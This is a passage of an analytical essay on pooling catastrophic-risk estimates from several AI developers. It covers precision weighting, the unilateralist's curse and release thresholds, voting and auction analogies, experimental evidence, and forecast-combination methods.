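A plain average needs no weights, so a group may prefer it if precision is hard to measure. Whether it beats the sharper estimate alone depends on how unequal the developers are. For two developers with variances σ₁² and σ₂², where the first is the smaller, the average has a variance of (σ₁² + σ₂²)/4. This is below σ₁² only if

σ₂² < 3σ₁².

The noisier estimate's variance must therefore be less than three times the other's, so its σ must be less than about 1.73 times the other's.

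A and B fail this test because B's variance is four times A's. Their plain average has noise of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for A alone. Giving A 80% of the weight and B 20% reduces the noise to 0.45. If B's noise were 0.7 instead of 1, the plain average would beat A alone, with noise of 0.43.

The limit rises in larger groups because more of the individual noise cancels out. If one developer has variance σ² and each of the other N − 1 has variance rσ², the plain average beats the best developer when r is less than N + 1. With ten developers, the average is still better even if the other nine each have almost eleven times the best one's variance. Relying on the single best developer therefore becomes a worse strategy as the group grows, unless that developer is far more reliable than the rest.

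Weighting can still improve on a plain average that passes this test. Exactly at the limit for two developers, correct weights would cut its variance by a quarter. The weights don't need to be perfect, since Martini and Sprenger report that any set between equal and optimal weights beats the plain average in this model.

### Should equals split the difference?

One objection to unequal weights comes from the philosophy of disagreement. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the "equal weight view", which holds that people should give the opinions of those they consider their epistemic peers as much weight as their own. In Elga's example, two friends who consider each other equally good judges watch a horse race and become equally confident that different horses won. If one of them could now reasonably be 70% confident of being right, then after many such disagreements that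 person could conclude that they were the better judge without ever having checked a result, which Elga considers absurd.

Inverse-variance weighting agrees with Elga about peers, because equal noise gives equal weights. But A and B are not peers. If their errors are normal with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, A's estimate will be closer to the truth than B's about 70% of the time. A's confidence comes from a known difference in noise, whereas the friend at the races had only the disagreement as evidence. Elga extends his view to advisers who are better or worse judges than oneself, and says that the view does not in general require simple averaging.

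Elga's argument still limits what can justify the weights. When developers A and B disagree, the gap between their estimates is no more evidence against one than against the other, so A cannot infer from it that B is noisier than A. A needs some other reason to give B's estimate less weight, such as evidence that B has judged similar systems less consistently.

The equal-weight rule has an exception for answers that seem absurd. If two friends split a restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably suspect that the second is wrong. According to Elga, this is because the first friend would have expected, even before doing the sum, that an absurd-looking answer would be wrong. But if each finds the other's answer equally absurd, and each has been right about equally often in past disputes of this kind, they should still give both answers equal weight.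 Developers with incompatible views of AI risk could easily be in that position.

Some philosophers reject equal weight even between peers. On what Elga calls the "right-reasons view", whoever judged the evidence correctly may stick to that judgement. This gives developers little help, because each will normally think that it judged correctly. A related worry is that someone with 99 peers would have to give their own thinking a weight of only 1%. Precision weighting doesn't remove this worry. Alongside 99 developers like B, A would get a weight of about 4%, although it is four times as precise as any of them. If the errors are independent, that weight is correct.

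The objection is strongest when the developers can't agree on whose estimate is more precise. Each may sincerely believe that its own testing is the best. Without outside evidence, equal weights are then a natural starting point, though they could lead the group to release in case one.

### What honest reporting adds

The derivation assumes that each developer reports its actual estimate. If developers want different outcomes, a weighted average gives them a reason to exaggerate. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015) describe the result as a "tug-of-war", in which people exaggerate and others exaggerate in response.

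In *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) model players who each want the weighted average to land as close as possible to their own target, and whose reports must stay within fixed limits. They prove that if all the targets differ, then in equilibrium every player except at most one reports a value at one of the limits. If one player reports a value between the limits, the average equals that player's target.

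If reports must lie between 0.1% and 50%, and each developer wants the pool to match its own estimate, then in case two B and C both report 50%. A reports 2.1%, which brings the pool to A's own estimate of 5%, and the group releases. In case one, B and C report 0.1%, and A reports 33%, which brings the pool to A's own estimate of 10%. In both cases, A ends up deciding alone and the group loses what B and C know.

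Much smaller distortions can also change the decision. In case two, A could secure a release by reporting 3.8% instead of 5%, if the others stayed honest. In case one, B would have to report about 1% instead of 5%, and C less than 0.002% instead of 1%. Inverse-variance weighting protects the group well against a dishonest C but poorly against a dishonest A. Without a lower limit on reports, even C could always secure a release, because log-odds have no lower bound.

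Developers could also misstate their noise. If B and C each claimed a σ of 0.5, all three weights would be equal, and the pooled risk in case one would fall from 7.9% to 3.7% even with every risk estimate unchanged.

Developers who all want the best estimate and accept the weights have no reason to exaggerate, because they share a single target. But a developer that cares only about the common good, and trusts its own figure more than its weight allows, has a different target from the others and the same incentive to exaggerate as a selfish one. The group could reduce this incentive by asking for the test results behind each figure, which are harder to exaggerate unnoticed than a single percentage. As Dietrich and List explain, it could also use the median, which a member cannot move further in its favoured direction by exaggerating. However, an unweighted median would ignore precision, and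 in case one it would be B's 5%, which favours release.

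## Acting without seeing the other estimates

Developers may refuse to share their risk estimates, for instance because the figures would reveal commercially sensitive test results. Bostrom and colleagues add that sharing the information can itself be dangerous. A developer that can't see the other estimates can't compute the pooled estimate, but it can still correct for the curse by considering when its own decision matters.

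A developer's choice changes the outcome only if every other developer holds back, because a release by any of them would have the same consequences. Game theorists call an actor in this position decisive, or pivotal. The developer should therefore estimate the value of a release on the assumption that the others have held back. That value will be lower than its own estimate suggests, because developers who hold back have probably seen something worrying.

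### Why naive action is not an equilibrium

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, an essay that borrows its mathematics from the theory of jury voting, uses this reasoning to argue that the curse afflicts only irrational actors. In its model, n scientists each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to do good or harm. Each has a private impression, favourable or unfavourable, which is right with probability p. Suppose they are all naive, and one of them has a favourable impression. If that scientist is decisive, the other n − 1 must all have unfavourable ones. The chance that publication would do good is then

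1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2)).

With five scientists who are each right 75% of the time, this is 1/28, or less than 4%. Someone who expects the others to be naive should therefore stay silent, so naive action isn't an equilibrium (a set of strategies nobody would want to depart from).

But universal silence isn't an equilibrium either. If the others would stay silent whatever they thought, their silence carries no information, and a scientist with a favourable impression should publish. In the essay's solution, the scientists randomise. With 15 scientists, each right 75% of the time, anyone with a favourable impression publishes with about 15% probability. As the group grows, the chance of publishing a harmful paper levels off (at 42% for this accuracy) instead of approaching 100%.

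The essay's formulas imply that a group of 15 rational unilateralists would publish 43% of harmful papers and suppress 18% of good ones, an average error rate of about 30%. A single scientist deciding for everyone would be wrong 25% of the time, and a majority vote 1.7% of the time. The essay calls rational unilateralists "still rather lousy" and recommends collaboration.

Unequal accuracy can remove the need to randomise. Suppose two scientists never communicate, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%. If the second has a favourable impression and the first stays silent because of an unfavourable one, the odds that publication would do good are (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.58, or a chance of 37%. The second should therefore defer completely to the first and stay silent whatever their own impression. The first can then follow their own impression, because the second's silence carries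 no information.

Deference is all or nothing here because an impression can only be favourable or unfavourable. With numerical estimates, the less accurate actor should sometimes act, because its estimate can be favourable enough to outweigh even a better judge's reluctance.

### Thresholds for equally noisy actors

With numerical estimates, each actor i can choose an action threshold tᵢ and act only if its estimate xᵢ is above it. The right thresholds satisfy

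E[V | xᵢ = tᵢ, all other xⱼ < tⱼ] = 0

for every actor. In words, an actor whose estimate is exactly at its threshold, and who supposes that everyone else has held back, should expect the step to be worth nothing either way. If it expected a gain, it should lower its threshold, and if it expected a loss, it should raise it.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best common threshold for a simple case. V is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so the step is as likely to be good as bad. Each actor's noise also has a standard deviation of 1. This threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four, compared with zero for naive actors. The corresponding correction in auctions is called bid shading.

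We can translate these thresholds into risks by treating V as how far the true log-odds are below the action line. This is a simplification, because the expected loss from a release isn't proportional to log-odds. If the action line is a 5% risk, each of two developers should release only if its raw estimate is below 3.0%, and each of four developers should do so only if its estimate is below 1.9%.

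### Thresholds for two unequally noisy actors

Developers B and C from the earlier example, with noise of 1 and 2, can illustrate what unequal noise changes. The prior for V stays the same, and the method works for any pair. If C's estimate is x, C can reason as follows.

1. C combines x with the prior. V then has an expected value of x/5 and a variance of 0.8.
2. C predicts B's estimate. Its expected value is also x/5, and its variance is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, so its standard deviation is 1.34.
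3. C supposes that B's estimate is below B's threshold, t_B. This cuts off the upper part of the distribution and leaves what statisticians call a truncated normal. The expected value of B's estimate falls by 1.34 × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (t_B − x/5)/1.34, φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z.
4. C lowers its expected V by 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for every unit by which B's expected estimate has fallen.

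C's threshold is the value of x at which the reduction in step 4 cancels the x/5 from step 1. B follows the same steps. Its estimate gives V an expected value of x/2 and a variance of 0.5. It predicts C's estimate with a variance of 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, and lowers its expected V by only 0.5/4.5 = 0.11 per unit.

Each threshold depends on the other, so finding them takes a few rounds of calculation. If B's threshold were zero, C's best threshold would be 3.42. Given that, B's best threshold is 0.055, which lowers C's to 3.29. After another round or two, the thresholds settle at 0.06 for B and 3.28 for C.

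When C's estimate is 3.28, C expects V to be 0.66 on its own evidence, and so expects B's estimate to be 0.66 too. If C supposes that B has held back, it expects B's estimate to be −0.82 instead, which is 1.48 lower. C's expected V falls by 0.44 times as much, to zero. When B's estimate is 0.06, B expects V to be only 0.03. B already thought there was a 94% chance that C's estimate would be below 3.28, so supposing that C has held back lowers the estimate B expects from C by just 0.28, and B's expected V by 0.03.

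C therefore needs almost all of the correction. It would act half the time if it were naive, but acts about 7% of the time with the right threshold. B still acts 48% of the time. B's inaction is informative because B is fairly precise and would often have acted. B learns little from C's inaction, partly because C is noisy and partly because C's high threshold nearly always keeps it from acting.

Some of the gap between 0.06 and 3.28 comes from the scale of C's readings, since a noisy developer often gets extreme results. With an action line of 5%, C's threshold corresponds to a raw estimate of 0.2% and B's to 4.7%. If each developer first combines its reading with the prior to allow for its own noise, the thresholds are about 2.7% for C and 4.9% for B. C still has to be more confident than B that the system is safe, but the difference is much smaller than it is between the raw estimates.

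When the difference in noise is wider, the noisier estimator defers nearly completely. For A and C, with noise of 0.5 and 2, the thresholds are almost exactly zero and 7.35. C acts in about one case in 2,000, and A can behave as if it were alone.

The usual advice is also ambiguous when estimates are unequally noisy. Bostrom and colleagues tell each actor to suppose that its estimate is the highest in the group, and also that everybody else thinks the action is a mistake. These suppositions are equivalent for equally noisy actors with a common threshold, but very different for C. If C has an estimate of 3.28 and supposes only that B's is lower, it learns almost nothing, because B's estimate could still be 2. If both developers applied the "highest estimate" version literally, B's threshold would be 0.35 and C's would be 1.20, making B too cautious and C far too ready to act. Each should instead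 suppose that the other developer's estimate is below that developer's threshold.

### What the thresholds are worth

The table gives the average V per decision under different rules, counting zero whenever nobody acts. All figures use the same standard normal prior.

| Rule | Noise 1 and 1 | Noise 1 and 2 | Noise 0.5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both act naively | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.268 |
| Plain average of estimates | 0.326 | 0.266 | 0.278 |
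| Sharper actor decides alone | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.357 |
| Correct thresholds, no communication | 0.308 | 0.284 | 0.357 |
| Weighted pool | 0.326 | 0.297 | 0.359 |
| Perfect knowledge of V | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.399 |

B and C do worse by acting naively than by pooling their estimates by precision, and correct thresholds recover about four fifths of that loss. The thresholds also do better than a plain average, even though averaging requires both developers to reveal their estimates. When the two estimates are equally noisy, thresholds recover only about three fifths of the loss, so communication helps more in that case than when one developer is more precise than the other.

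Letting B decide alone is worth 0.282, almost as much as the 0.284 from the correct thresholds. Letting C act on an exceptionally favourable estimate adds only 0.002. If C is unsure how to calculate its threshold, it would lose very little by never acting alone.

It also matters which developer makes the correction. If B stays naive and C chooses its best threshold in response, the average value is 0.284, the same to three decimal places as when both make the correction. If C stays naive and B chooses its best threshold in response, the average is only 0.235. B can't stop C from releasing, so B's caution mostly makes it miss good opportunities.

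Correct thresholds prevent some wrongful releases but also block some beneficial ones. If the true value is −1, they reduce the chance of a wrongful release by B or C from 42% to 16%. If it is +1, they raise the chance that neither acts from 5% to 15%. These errors balance because the prior treats good and bad steps as equally likely and equally large. If the prior made catastrophe more likely or more severe, both developers would need higher thresholds.

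Each developer also has to know how many others could act. If a rival has no comparable system, its inactivity is not evidence of a worrying risk estimate. A developer that assumes every inactive company has made a worrying estimate will hold back too much.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations, and note that the value of a real decision is seldom a single number. They suggest a simpler rule, that an actor should go ahead only if it thinks a majority of those able to act would be in favour. In this model, the rule doesn't help an actor who knows only its own estimate. If C's estimate is above zero, C's best guess of B's estimate is also above zero, so C would expect B to agree and would behave just like a naive actor. To benefit from the rule, an actor needs some independent evidence of what others think, such as their public statements or earlier decisions.

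### Less-informed voters

Voters face a similar problem when some know more than others. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) describes an election between the status quo and an alternative whose cost is either high or low. Everyone prefers the alternative if its cost is low and the status quo if the alternative's cost is high. At least one voter knows the cost, and the others think there is a 90% chance it is high.

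Uninformed voters do best to abstain and leave the decision to the informed voters, even though they are 90% sure that the status quo is better. If all the uninformed voted for the status quo, one of them could be decisive only if somebody had voted for the alternative. Only an informed voter who knew the cost was low would do that, so the uninformed voter should have chosen the alternative too. If all the uninformed voted for the alternative, the same reasoning would favour the status quo.

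For a developer, holding back is much like abstaining, because C's inaction leaves B free to decide whether to release. If both had to approve a release, C would instead have to approve most of the time to avoid vetoing releases that B supports. By symmetry, its threshold would be −3.28, and it would approve about 93% of the time.

*Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) replaces the split between informed and ignorant citizens with a continuous range of expertise. Each citizen knows their own chance of being right, which lies between 50% and 100%, and can vote or abstain. Voting takes no effort or money. In equilibrium, citizens vote only if their chance of being right is above a threshold. If expertise is spread evenly over the range, the threshold in a large election is about 71%, and 59% of citizens vote, including some whose expertise is below the average of 75%. If even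 the best-informed citizen is right only 51% of the time, 56% still vote.

McMurray explains why people with modest expertise keep voting when thousands of others know more. A vote is decisive when the count is almost tied. A near tie means that surprisingly many experts have made mistakes, and a lead of one or two votes is only weak evidence about which side is right. This level of participation is also best for the electorate, because many moderately informed votes can together outweigh a few expert ones.

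The result doesn't carry over to unilateral release. A developer's choice changes the outcome only when all the others have held back, and the more of them there are, the stronger the evidence of danger. The common threshold therefore rises from 0.54 to 1 as the group grows from two to four. Also, a group can outvote a mistaken voter, but nobody can reverse a mistaken release. A moderately informed developer may therefore cast a useful vote in a group decision but still be a poor candidate for acting alone.

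### Bidders and private gains

Less-informed bidders in an auction sometimes bid very high instead of being more cautious. *Successful Uninformed Bidding* (Hernando-Veciana, 2003) gives an example with three bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them. One bidder knows the item's value and bids exactly that. The other two know only the range of possible values. The winner pays the highest losing bid.

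With one item for sale, the uninformed bidders should bid the minimum. If either bid more, it could win only by paying the item's full value or more. With two identical items, each bidder can buy one and both winners pay the third-highest bid. The uninformed bidders should now bid the maximum, because they then always win over the informed bidder and pay the true value.

What a winning bidder learns depends on the number of items. With one item, the winner learns only that everyone else bid less, which is the bad news behind the winner's curse. With several items, a bidder close to the margin also learns that some others were willing to bid more. This is good news, and Hernando-Veciana calls the effect of ignoring it the loser's curse. Both curses are stronger for less-informed bidders, because their own information is weaker and their rivals' is better.

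A unilateral release resembles the sale of a single item, because a developer whose decision changes the outcome learns only that all the others' estimates were unfavourable. If release required several developers to agree, that developer would also learn that some of the others were in favour. Developers with noisier estimates would then have a reason to be less cautious, as in the auction with two items.

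Even when only one item is for sale, a difference in precision does not always make one bidder more cautious than the other. *An Asymmetric Common-Value Auction Model* (Hausch, 1987) shows that two bidders whose private signals differ in precision follow the same bidding strategy under a restriction on that difference. One reason is that when the winner pays the other's bid, bidding slightly more matters only if the two bids are nearly tied. At a tie, both bidders draw conclusions from the same pair of signals, so neither has more to correct for. In the release model, B and C instead condition on very different information, since B supposes that C is anywhere below 3.28, while C supposes that B is anywhere below 0.06.

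The payoffs also differ. A bidder who gives way to a better-informed rival gets nothing, but if C gives way to B and B makes a good release, C gains exactly as much as if it had released the system itself.

This stops being true if developers gain from being first. Suppose C receives a private bonus of 0.5, half a standard deviation of V, for being the only one to release. C should then act whenever its expected V, given that B holds back, is above −0.5. If B keeps its threshold of 0.06, C's best threshold falls from 3.28 to about −0.3. C would release on evidence that looks slightly unfavourable even before it considers why B has held back. The race model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows the same conflict in the costs. A planner acting for both players counts the loss from catastrophe twice, because both would suffer it, while each player counts only its own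 share. The thresholds in the table therefore apply only to developers who care about the common result and not about who produces it.

### How people behave in experiments

People sometimes leave decisions to those who know more. For *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005) ran four sessions with 14 Princeton students in each. In every round, groups of seven tried to identify which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each student uncovered one ball, which had a 25% chance of revealing the answer and otherwise showed nothing useful. They then voted for a jar or abstained. Everyone in the group received 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong.

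Over 1,680 decisions, students who had seen the answer always voted for it. Uninformed students abstained in 91% of their choices when the jars were equally likely to be correct, and in 73% when one jar had a 5/9 chance of being correct. The prediction was 100% in both cases. In the second case, about 20% of uninformed choices were votes for the likelier jar, so some students followed their slight reason to prefer it.

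A harder test added computer votes for the first jar in every round. Uninformed students should then sometimes vote for the second jar to cancel out the computer's votes, even though they have no evidence for that jar. With equally likely jars and two computer votes, they did so 43% of the time, against a predicted 36%. With four computer votes, they did so 77% of the time, against a predicted 76%.

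The students had two advantages that developers lack. They knew for certain whether they had seen the answer, and they played 30 short rounds. Other evidence on strategic reasoning is mixed. According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, Hendricks and colleagues found that firms' bidding in US federal auctions was impressively rational. But McMurray cites an experiment by Esponda and Vespa in which people failed to vote strategically even in a very simple setting.

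The most direct evidence on the curse comes from *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), which reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplemental experiments with another 847. Some gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others had members of the public play economic games. In every experiment, any one member could impose an event on the whole group, and all members had the same goal but different information.

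Participants usually imposed events too often. Many acted when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. But people disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, so they sometimes declined to impose events that looked desirable. The tendency to impose too often was generally stronger.

Baldava describes one of the games in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the fifth experiment. A prize is in box A or box B with equal probability. The group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member gets a private signal that points to one box and has a stated strength, between 51% and 100%, which is the probability that the signal is right. Each member must decide how strong a signal for B has to be before they insist on B.

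The right answer depends heavily on group size. If everyone uses threshold T and all signal strengths are equally likely, a member holds back with probability T² when the prize is in B and T(2 − T) when it is in A. Each silent member therefore multiplies the odds in favour of B by T/(2 − T). At the correct threshold, this exactly offsets the member's own signal:

T/(1 − T) × (T/(2 − T))^(N−1) = 1.

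The solution is a threshold of 67% for two people, 74% for three, 82% for five, 89% for ten and 97% for fifty. From the experimental data, Baldava estimates that participants' actual thresholds averaged about 76% for three people and rose by only 0.025 percentage points for each extra member, which gives 77% for fifty. Participants seem to have almost ignored how many others could act.

The consequences of using the wrong threshold grow with the size of the group. If ten people all use a threshold of 76%, they will wrongly open B in 45% of the rounds in which the prize is in A. The correct, higher threshold would reduce this to 12%, but they would miss the prize in 9% of the rounds in which it is in B, up from less than 1%.

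Small groups are a partial exception. In Baldava's approximation, raising the prize from one cent to a dollar raises the average threshold by 4.4 points. For three people, the threshold becomes about 80%, more cautious than the correct 74%. Lewis and colleagues likewise found that fear of responsibility reduces the excess when only a few people can act and they know that the stakes are high. A handful of leading AI developers might fit that description, but a general reluctance to be blamed would make a precise developer hesitate as well as a noisy one, whereas in the two-developer example nearly all the benefit comes from the noisier one's restraint.

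## When nobody knows how precise each estimator is

The developers need to know each other's noise levels to compute both the pooled estimate and the action thresholds. For A, B and C these levels were 0.5, 1 and 2 on the log-odds scale, but real developers would have to estimate them. They could look at each developer's past errors, ask each developer how precise it is, or see how far each estimate lies from the rest. Any of these methods can fail badly enough to make a plain average a better choice than a weighted one.

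### Past errors

Suppose a developer has made n earlier estimates and everyone now knows how wrong each one was. The usual estimate of its variance, s², adds up the squared distances of these errors from their own average and divides by n − 1. If the errors are normal, the relative standard error of s² is

√(2/(n − 1)).

*Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* (Cowan, 2018) gives an equivalent formula for particle physicists, who have the same problem when they combine measurements with uncertain error sizes. Nine past cases leave a relative standard error of 50% in the estimate of an estimator's variance. It takes 51 cases to reduce this to 20%, and 201 to reach 10%.

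An error of 50% can make two equally precise developers look very unequal. If each has nine past cases, one will seem at least four times as precise as the other in about one comparison out of 15. The true ratio between A and B is also four. But ranking developers is easier than measuring the gap between them. Nine cases each would put A and B in the right order about 97% of the time.

These figures are optimistic for AI risk because they assume that each past case reveals the exact size of the error. A release shows only whether a catastrophe followed. Ten releases in a row without a catastrophe have a 60% chance if each carries the 5% risk its developer estimated, and a 35% chance if each risk is really 10%. Developers could build a longer record on questions that resolve quickly, but skill at those questions may not carry over to estimating catastrophe risk. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in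 *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, caution that past performance may not represent the current task.

Weights based on a source's record are worth using only if the record is long enough. The statisticians Graybill and Deal studied this for two sources with normal errors, replacing each unknown variance in the inverse-variance formula with its estimate. According to *Performance of the Graybill-Deal Estimator via Pitman Closeness Criterion*, by Nie, Sinha and Hedayat, the pooled estimate has a smaller mean squared error than either source alone, whatever the true variances, only if both sources have at least 11 observations, or one has 10 and the other at least 19. Later work extended the result to any number of sources.

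The condition is hardest to meet when one source is far noisier than the other. Pooling then barely improves on the better source, and a short record will occasionally give the noisy source much too much weight. These failures matter less if estimates are judged by which is more often closer to the truth. Nie and colleagues report that five observations from each of two sources are enough by that standard. A group deciding about a possible catastrophe should probably use the stricter test, because such a group most needs to avoid large errors.

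Graybill and Deal compared the pool with each single source, but developers could also use a plain average, which needs no record of past cases. If two developers are equally precise, weights estimated from n past cases per developer raise the pool's squared error by exactly 1/n relative to the plain average. With nine cases each, the increase is 11%, and estimated weights beat the plain average once the noisier developer's variance is more than about 1.9 times the other's. A and B are well past that point. Their estimated weights would give a pool with noise of 0.47, compared with 0.45 for the correct weights and 0.56 for a plain average.

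### One false claim

Developers could instead state their own σ. They may know things about their testing that aren't on record, but they may also be overconfident. In *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments*, Klein and Sprenger cite research in which perceived and actual expertise differ, and list professional reputation, age and gender among the things that people mistake for expertise. Even an honest developer will overestimate its precision if it relies on reruns of its own assessment.

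Suppose A and B state their noise correctly, but C, whose noise is 2, claims 0.5. The group now believes that the precisions are 4, 1 and 4, so it gives A and C weights of 4/9 each and B a weight of 1/9. The pool's actual variance is

(16 × 0.25 + 1 × 1 + 16 × 4)/81 = 69/81 = 0.85.

Its noise has therefore risen from 0.436 to 0.923, which is worse than the plain average's 0.764. The group can't see this and reports noise of 1/√9 = 0.333, because the claimed precisions add up to 9.

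In the earlier example where the true risk is one log-odds unit above the action line, the group would now wrongly release the system 14% of the time, up from 1.1% with correct weights, while believing the rate was about 0.1%. If A, B and C estimate the risk at 10%, 5% and 1%, the false claim lowers the pooled risk from 7.9% to 3.4%, below the 6% action line. The group would be 96% sure the release was acceptable, when the correct weights imply a 75% chance that it wasn't.

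Smaller exaggerations also make the pool less precise. If C claims noise of 1, half its true value, the pool is exactly as noisy as A's estimate alone. If C claims about 0.6, the pool is as noisy as the plain average. These aren't extreme mistakes. Cowan writes that when physicists choose an error size by a fairly arbitrary recipe, reasonable choices can differ by a factor of two.

Understating precision does less harm than overstating it. If A, the most precise developer, claims noise of 2 instead of 0.5, the pool's noise rises to 0.75, still slightly below the plain average. C's error is the same size in the opposite direction, but it gives C's very noisy estimate much more weight, whereas A's error mainly shifts weight to B. Wrongly accepting a claim of high precision is therefore more harmful than wrongly rejecting one, at least in this example.

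### Distance from the group

The estimates contain some evidence about noise. In the example, A's 10% and C's 1% are 2.4 log-odds units apart, although both developers claim noise of 0.5. If all three claims were true, the estimates would differ this much only about three times in a thousand. At least one claim is probably false, but the gap between A and C doesn't show which. Only B's estimate can help identify it, and that estimate is noisy too.

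One response is to give less weight to whoever is furthest from the middle. Su and colleagues include such a term in their method. Used alone, with the plain average of the log-odds as the middle, it would give B 88% of the weight in this example just because B's estimate lies between the other two. Su and colleagues point out that someone who disagrees with the crowd may have valuable private information, which such a rule would discard. Their full method also keeps the weights close to ones based on past accuracy. It beat methods that used only one of the two sources of evidence, both for Walmart sales and for economic forecasts by a changing panel of experts.

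Cowan reaches a similar compromise by treating each stated variance as an uncertain measurement of the true one. *Higher-order asymptotic corrections and their application to the Gamma Variance Model* (2023) sets out the version for averaging several measurements. Let vᵢ be the variance that developer i claims, r the relative uncertainty in the claimed σ, and m the pooled estimate. The best-fitting variance for developer i is then

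(vᵢ + 2r²(xᵢ − m)²) / (1 + 2r²).

If r is zero, this is the claimed variance. If r is above zero, a developer's variance grows with the distance between its estimate and the pool, so an outlier loses weight. Since m depends on the weights and the weights depend on m, the group recalculates each in turn until they stop changing. The result is the same as assuming that errors follow Student's t distribution, under which large errors are more common than under the normal distribution.

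Let r be 0.5 for the three developers, which is the uncertainty that remains after three past cases. C's weight falls from 44% to 10%, and the pooled risk rises from 3.4% to 6.9%. The group correctly holds back, even though nobody has discovered that C's claim was false.

This works only because B's estimate is closer to A's than to C's. If B had estimated 2.1% instead of 5%, A would have become the outlier. The same calculation would cut A's weight to 10% and give a pooled risk of 1.5%, although the correct weights give 6.7%. The group would release the system after discounting the developer whose estimate was the most precise and the highest.

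Discounting outliers can help against the unilateralist's curse when the outlier is an optimist. But it also discounts a lone pessimistic developer, who may have found a danger that everyone else missed. A group would do better to ask for the evidence behind an outlying estimate before reducing its weight.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have used estimated weights to combine forecasts since the 1960s, and have often found that a plain average does better. They call this the forecast combination puzzle, because correct weights can never do worse than equal ones.

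Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, tested estimated weights on forecasts of US unemployment. They chose six professional forecasters who had answered at least 70 of the 80 quarterly surveys between 2000 and 2019. For each quarter from 2006 onwards, they calculated the weights that would have worked best on earlier data and applied them to the new forecasts. The weighted forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.1613, about 3% higher than the plain average's 0.1563, even though the forecasters differed widely in accuracy. Their individual errors ranged from 0.1557 to 0.3679, and only the best forecaster beat the plain average.

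The puzzle arises because unequal weights often have little to gain and a good deal to lose. If these six forecasters' errors had been independent and their mean squared errors known in advance, inverse-variance weights would have improved on the plain average by only about 8%. Errors in estimating the weights from a short record can easily erase that gain. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (van Eijk and Ghosh, 2025) quotes a review that gives the same reason and adds that simple averaging often cancels individual biases.

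The unemployment result may overstate the problem for A, B and C. Liu and Vasnev's weights also account for how much the forecasters' errors move together, so they require estimates of six variances and 15 covariances, at first from only about six years of data. Inverse-variance weights would need only the six variances, though Su and colleagues note that these weights too can be unstable when data are limited. Developers could also differ in precision much more than professional economists do. For A, B and C, correct weights reduce the plain average's squared error by 67%, which leaves far more room for mistakes in estimating the weights.

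Liu and Vasnev got a much bigger improvement by correcting for past errors, without changing the weights. Errors tended to persist from one quarter to the next, so they added half of the last quarter's error to each new plain average, which cut its squared error by 49%. The same correction also greatly improved the forecasts with estimated weights, but these still came second. AI developers can't use this method for catastrophic risk, because they don't find out each quarter how far off their estimates were.

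### Moving part of the way to equal weights

A group doesn't have to choose between trusting its estimated weights completely and ignoring them. It can use

weight = λ/N + (1 − λ) × estimated weight,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this shrinkage. At λ = 1 every developer has the same weight, and at λ = 0 the group uses the estimated weights unchanged.

For two developers with nine past cases each, shrinking the estimated weights halfway toward equal weights is a good safeguard. It reduces the loss from having to estimate the weights from 11% to about 3% if the developers are equally precise, and raises the pool's noise only from 0.47 to 0.49 if they are A and B.

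Shrinkage gives weaker protection against a false claim. The table shows the pool's actual noise for A, B and C.

| Weights | All claims true | C falsely claims 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| As claimed | 0.436 | 0.923 |
| Halfway to equal | 0.537 | 0.832 |
| Equal | 0.764 | 0.764 |

Which row is best depends on how likely C's claim is to be false. Judged by average squared error, the claimed weights are best if that chance is below about 38%, equal weights are best if it is above about 73%, and halfway weights are best in between. But if the group has a specific reason to doubt C, it should reduce C's weight and keep the ratio between A's and B's weights the same. Moving everyone's weights toward equal makes more sense when any of the claims could be wrong.

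Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, tested shrinkage on forecasts of how much more US shares would return than Treasury bills. They combined 13 forecasting models, each based on a different economic or financial indicator, from 1996 to 2019, and estimated λ from the data. For one-month forecasts, estimated weights and equal weights both did worse than the benchmark, but the blend beat it, reducing squared error by up to 5.4%.

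The best λ was close to 1 for short horizons and fell as the horizon lengthened. At 12 and 24 months, versions of the estimated weights that corrected for bias or favoured recent data did best. In data extended to the end of 2024, the blend still did best at one month, though the gains were generally smaller. The right amount of shrinkage may therefore differ between settings, and developers with no outcomes to learn from would have to choose λ by judgement.

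Feng and colleagues also identify when equal weights are exactly right. The sum of a forecaster's error variance and its error covariances with all the others must be the same for every forecaster. If the errors are independent, this means all forecasters must have the same error variance.

A group that forbids negative weights already shrinks its weights a little without choosing a λ. According to *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025), requiring weights to be non-negative and sum to one has the same effect as shrinking the estimated variances and covariances. The constraint doesn't protect A, B and C, because inverse-variance weights are always positive.

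### How wrong the weights can be

Despite the puzzle, a group can sometimes justify unequal weights without excellent data. Klein and Sprenger prove two theorems for estimates with independent, unbiased errors, each giving a condition under which imperfect weights are sure to do at least as well as a plain average. Let wᵢ be the group's weight for estimate i and wᵢ* the optimal, inverse-variance weight.

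The first theorem requires the weights to rank everyone correctly and not exaggerate the differences. For any two members, where i has at least as much weight as j, the condition is

1 ≤ wᵢ/wⱼ ≤ wᵢ*/wⱼ*.

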